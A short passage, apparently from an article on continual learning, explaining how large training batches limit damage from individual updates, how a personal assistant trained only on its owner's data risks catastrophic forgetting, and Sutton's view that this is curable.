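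Large batches reduce the damage. When Cursor updates Tab, the batch contains responses from many people doing many kinds of programming, so a change that helped one of them and harmed the rest would raise the reward very little. A person's own assistant learns only from that person. If its owner spends a month on tables, nothing in that month's data keeps its French from getting worse. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it is "totally curable" with the right algorithm, and he and Javed hope to demonstrate this at Oak Lab within a couple of years.
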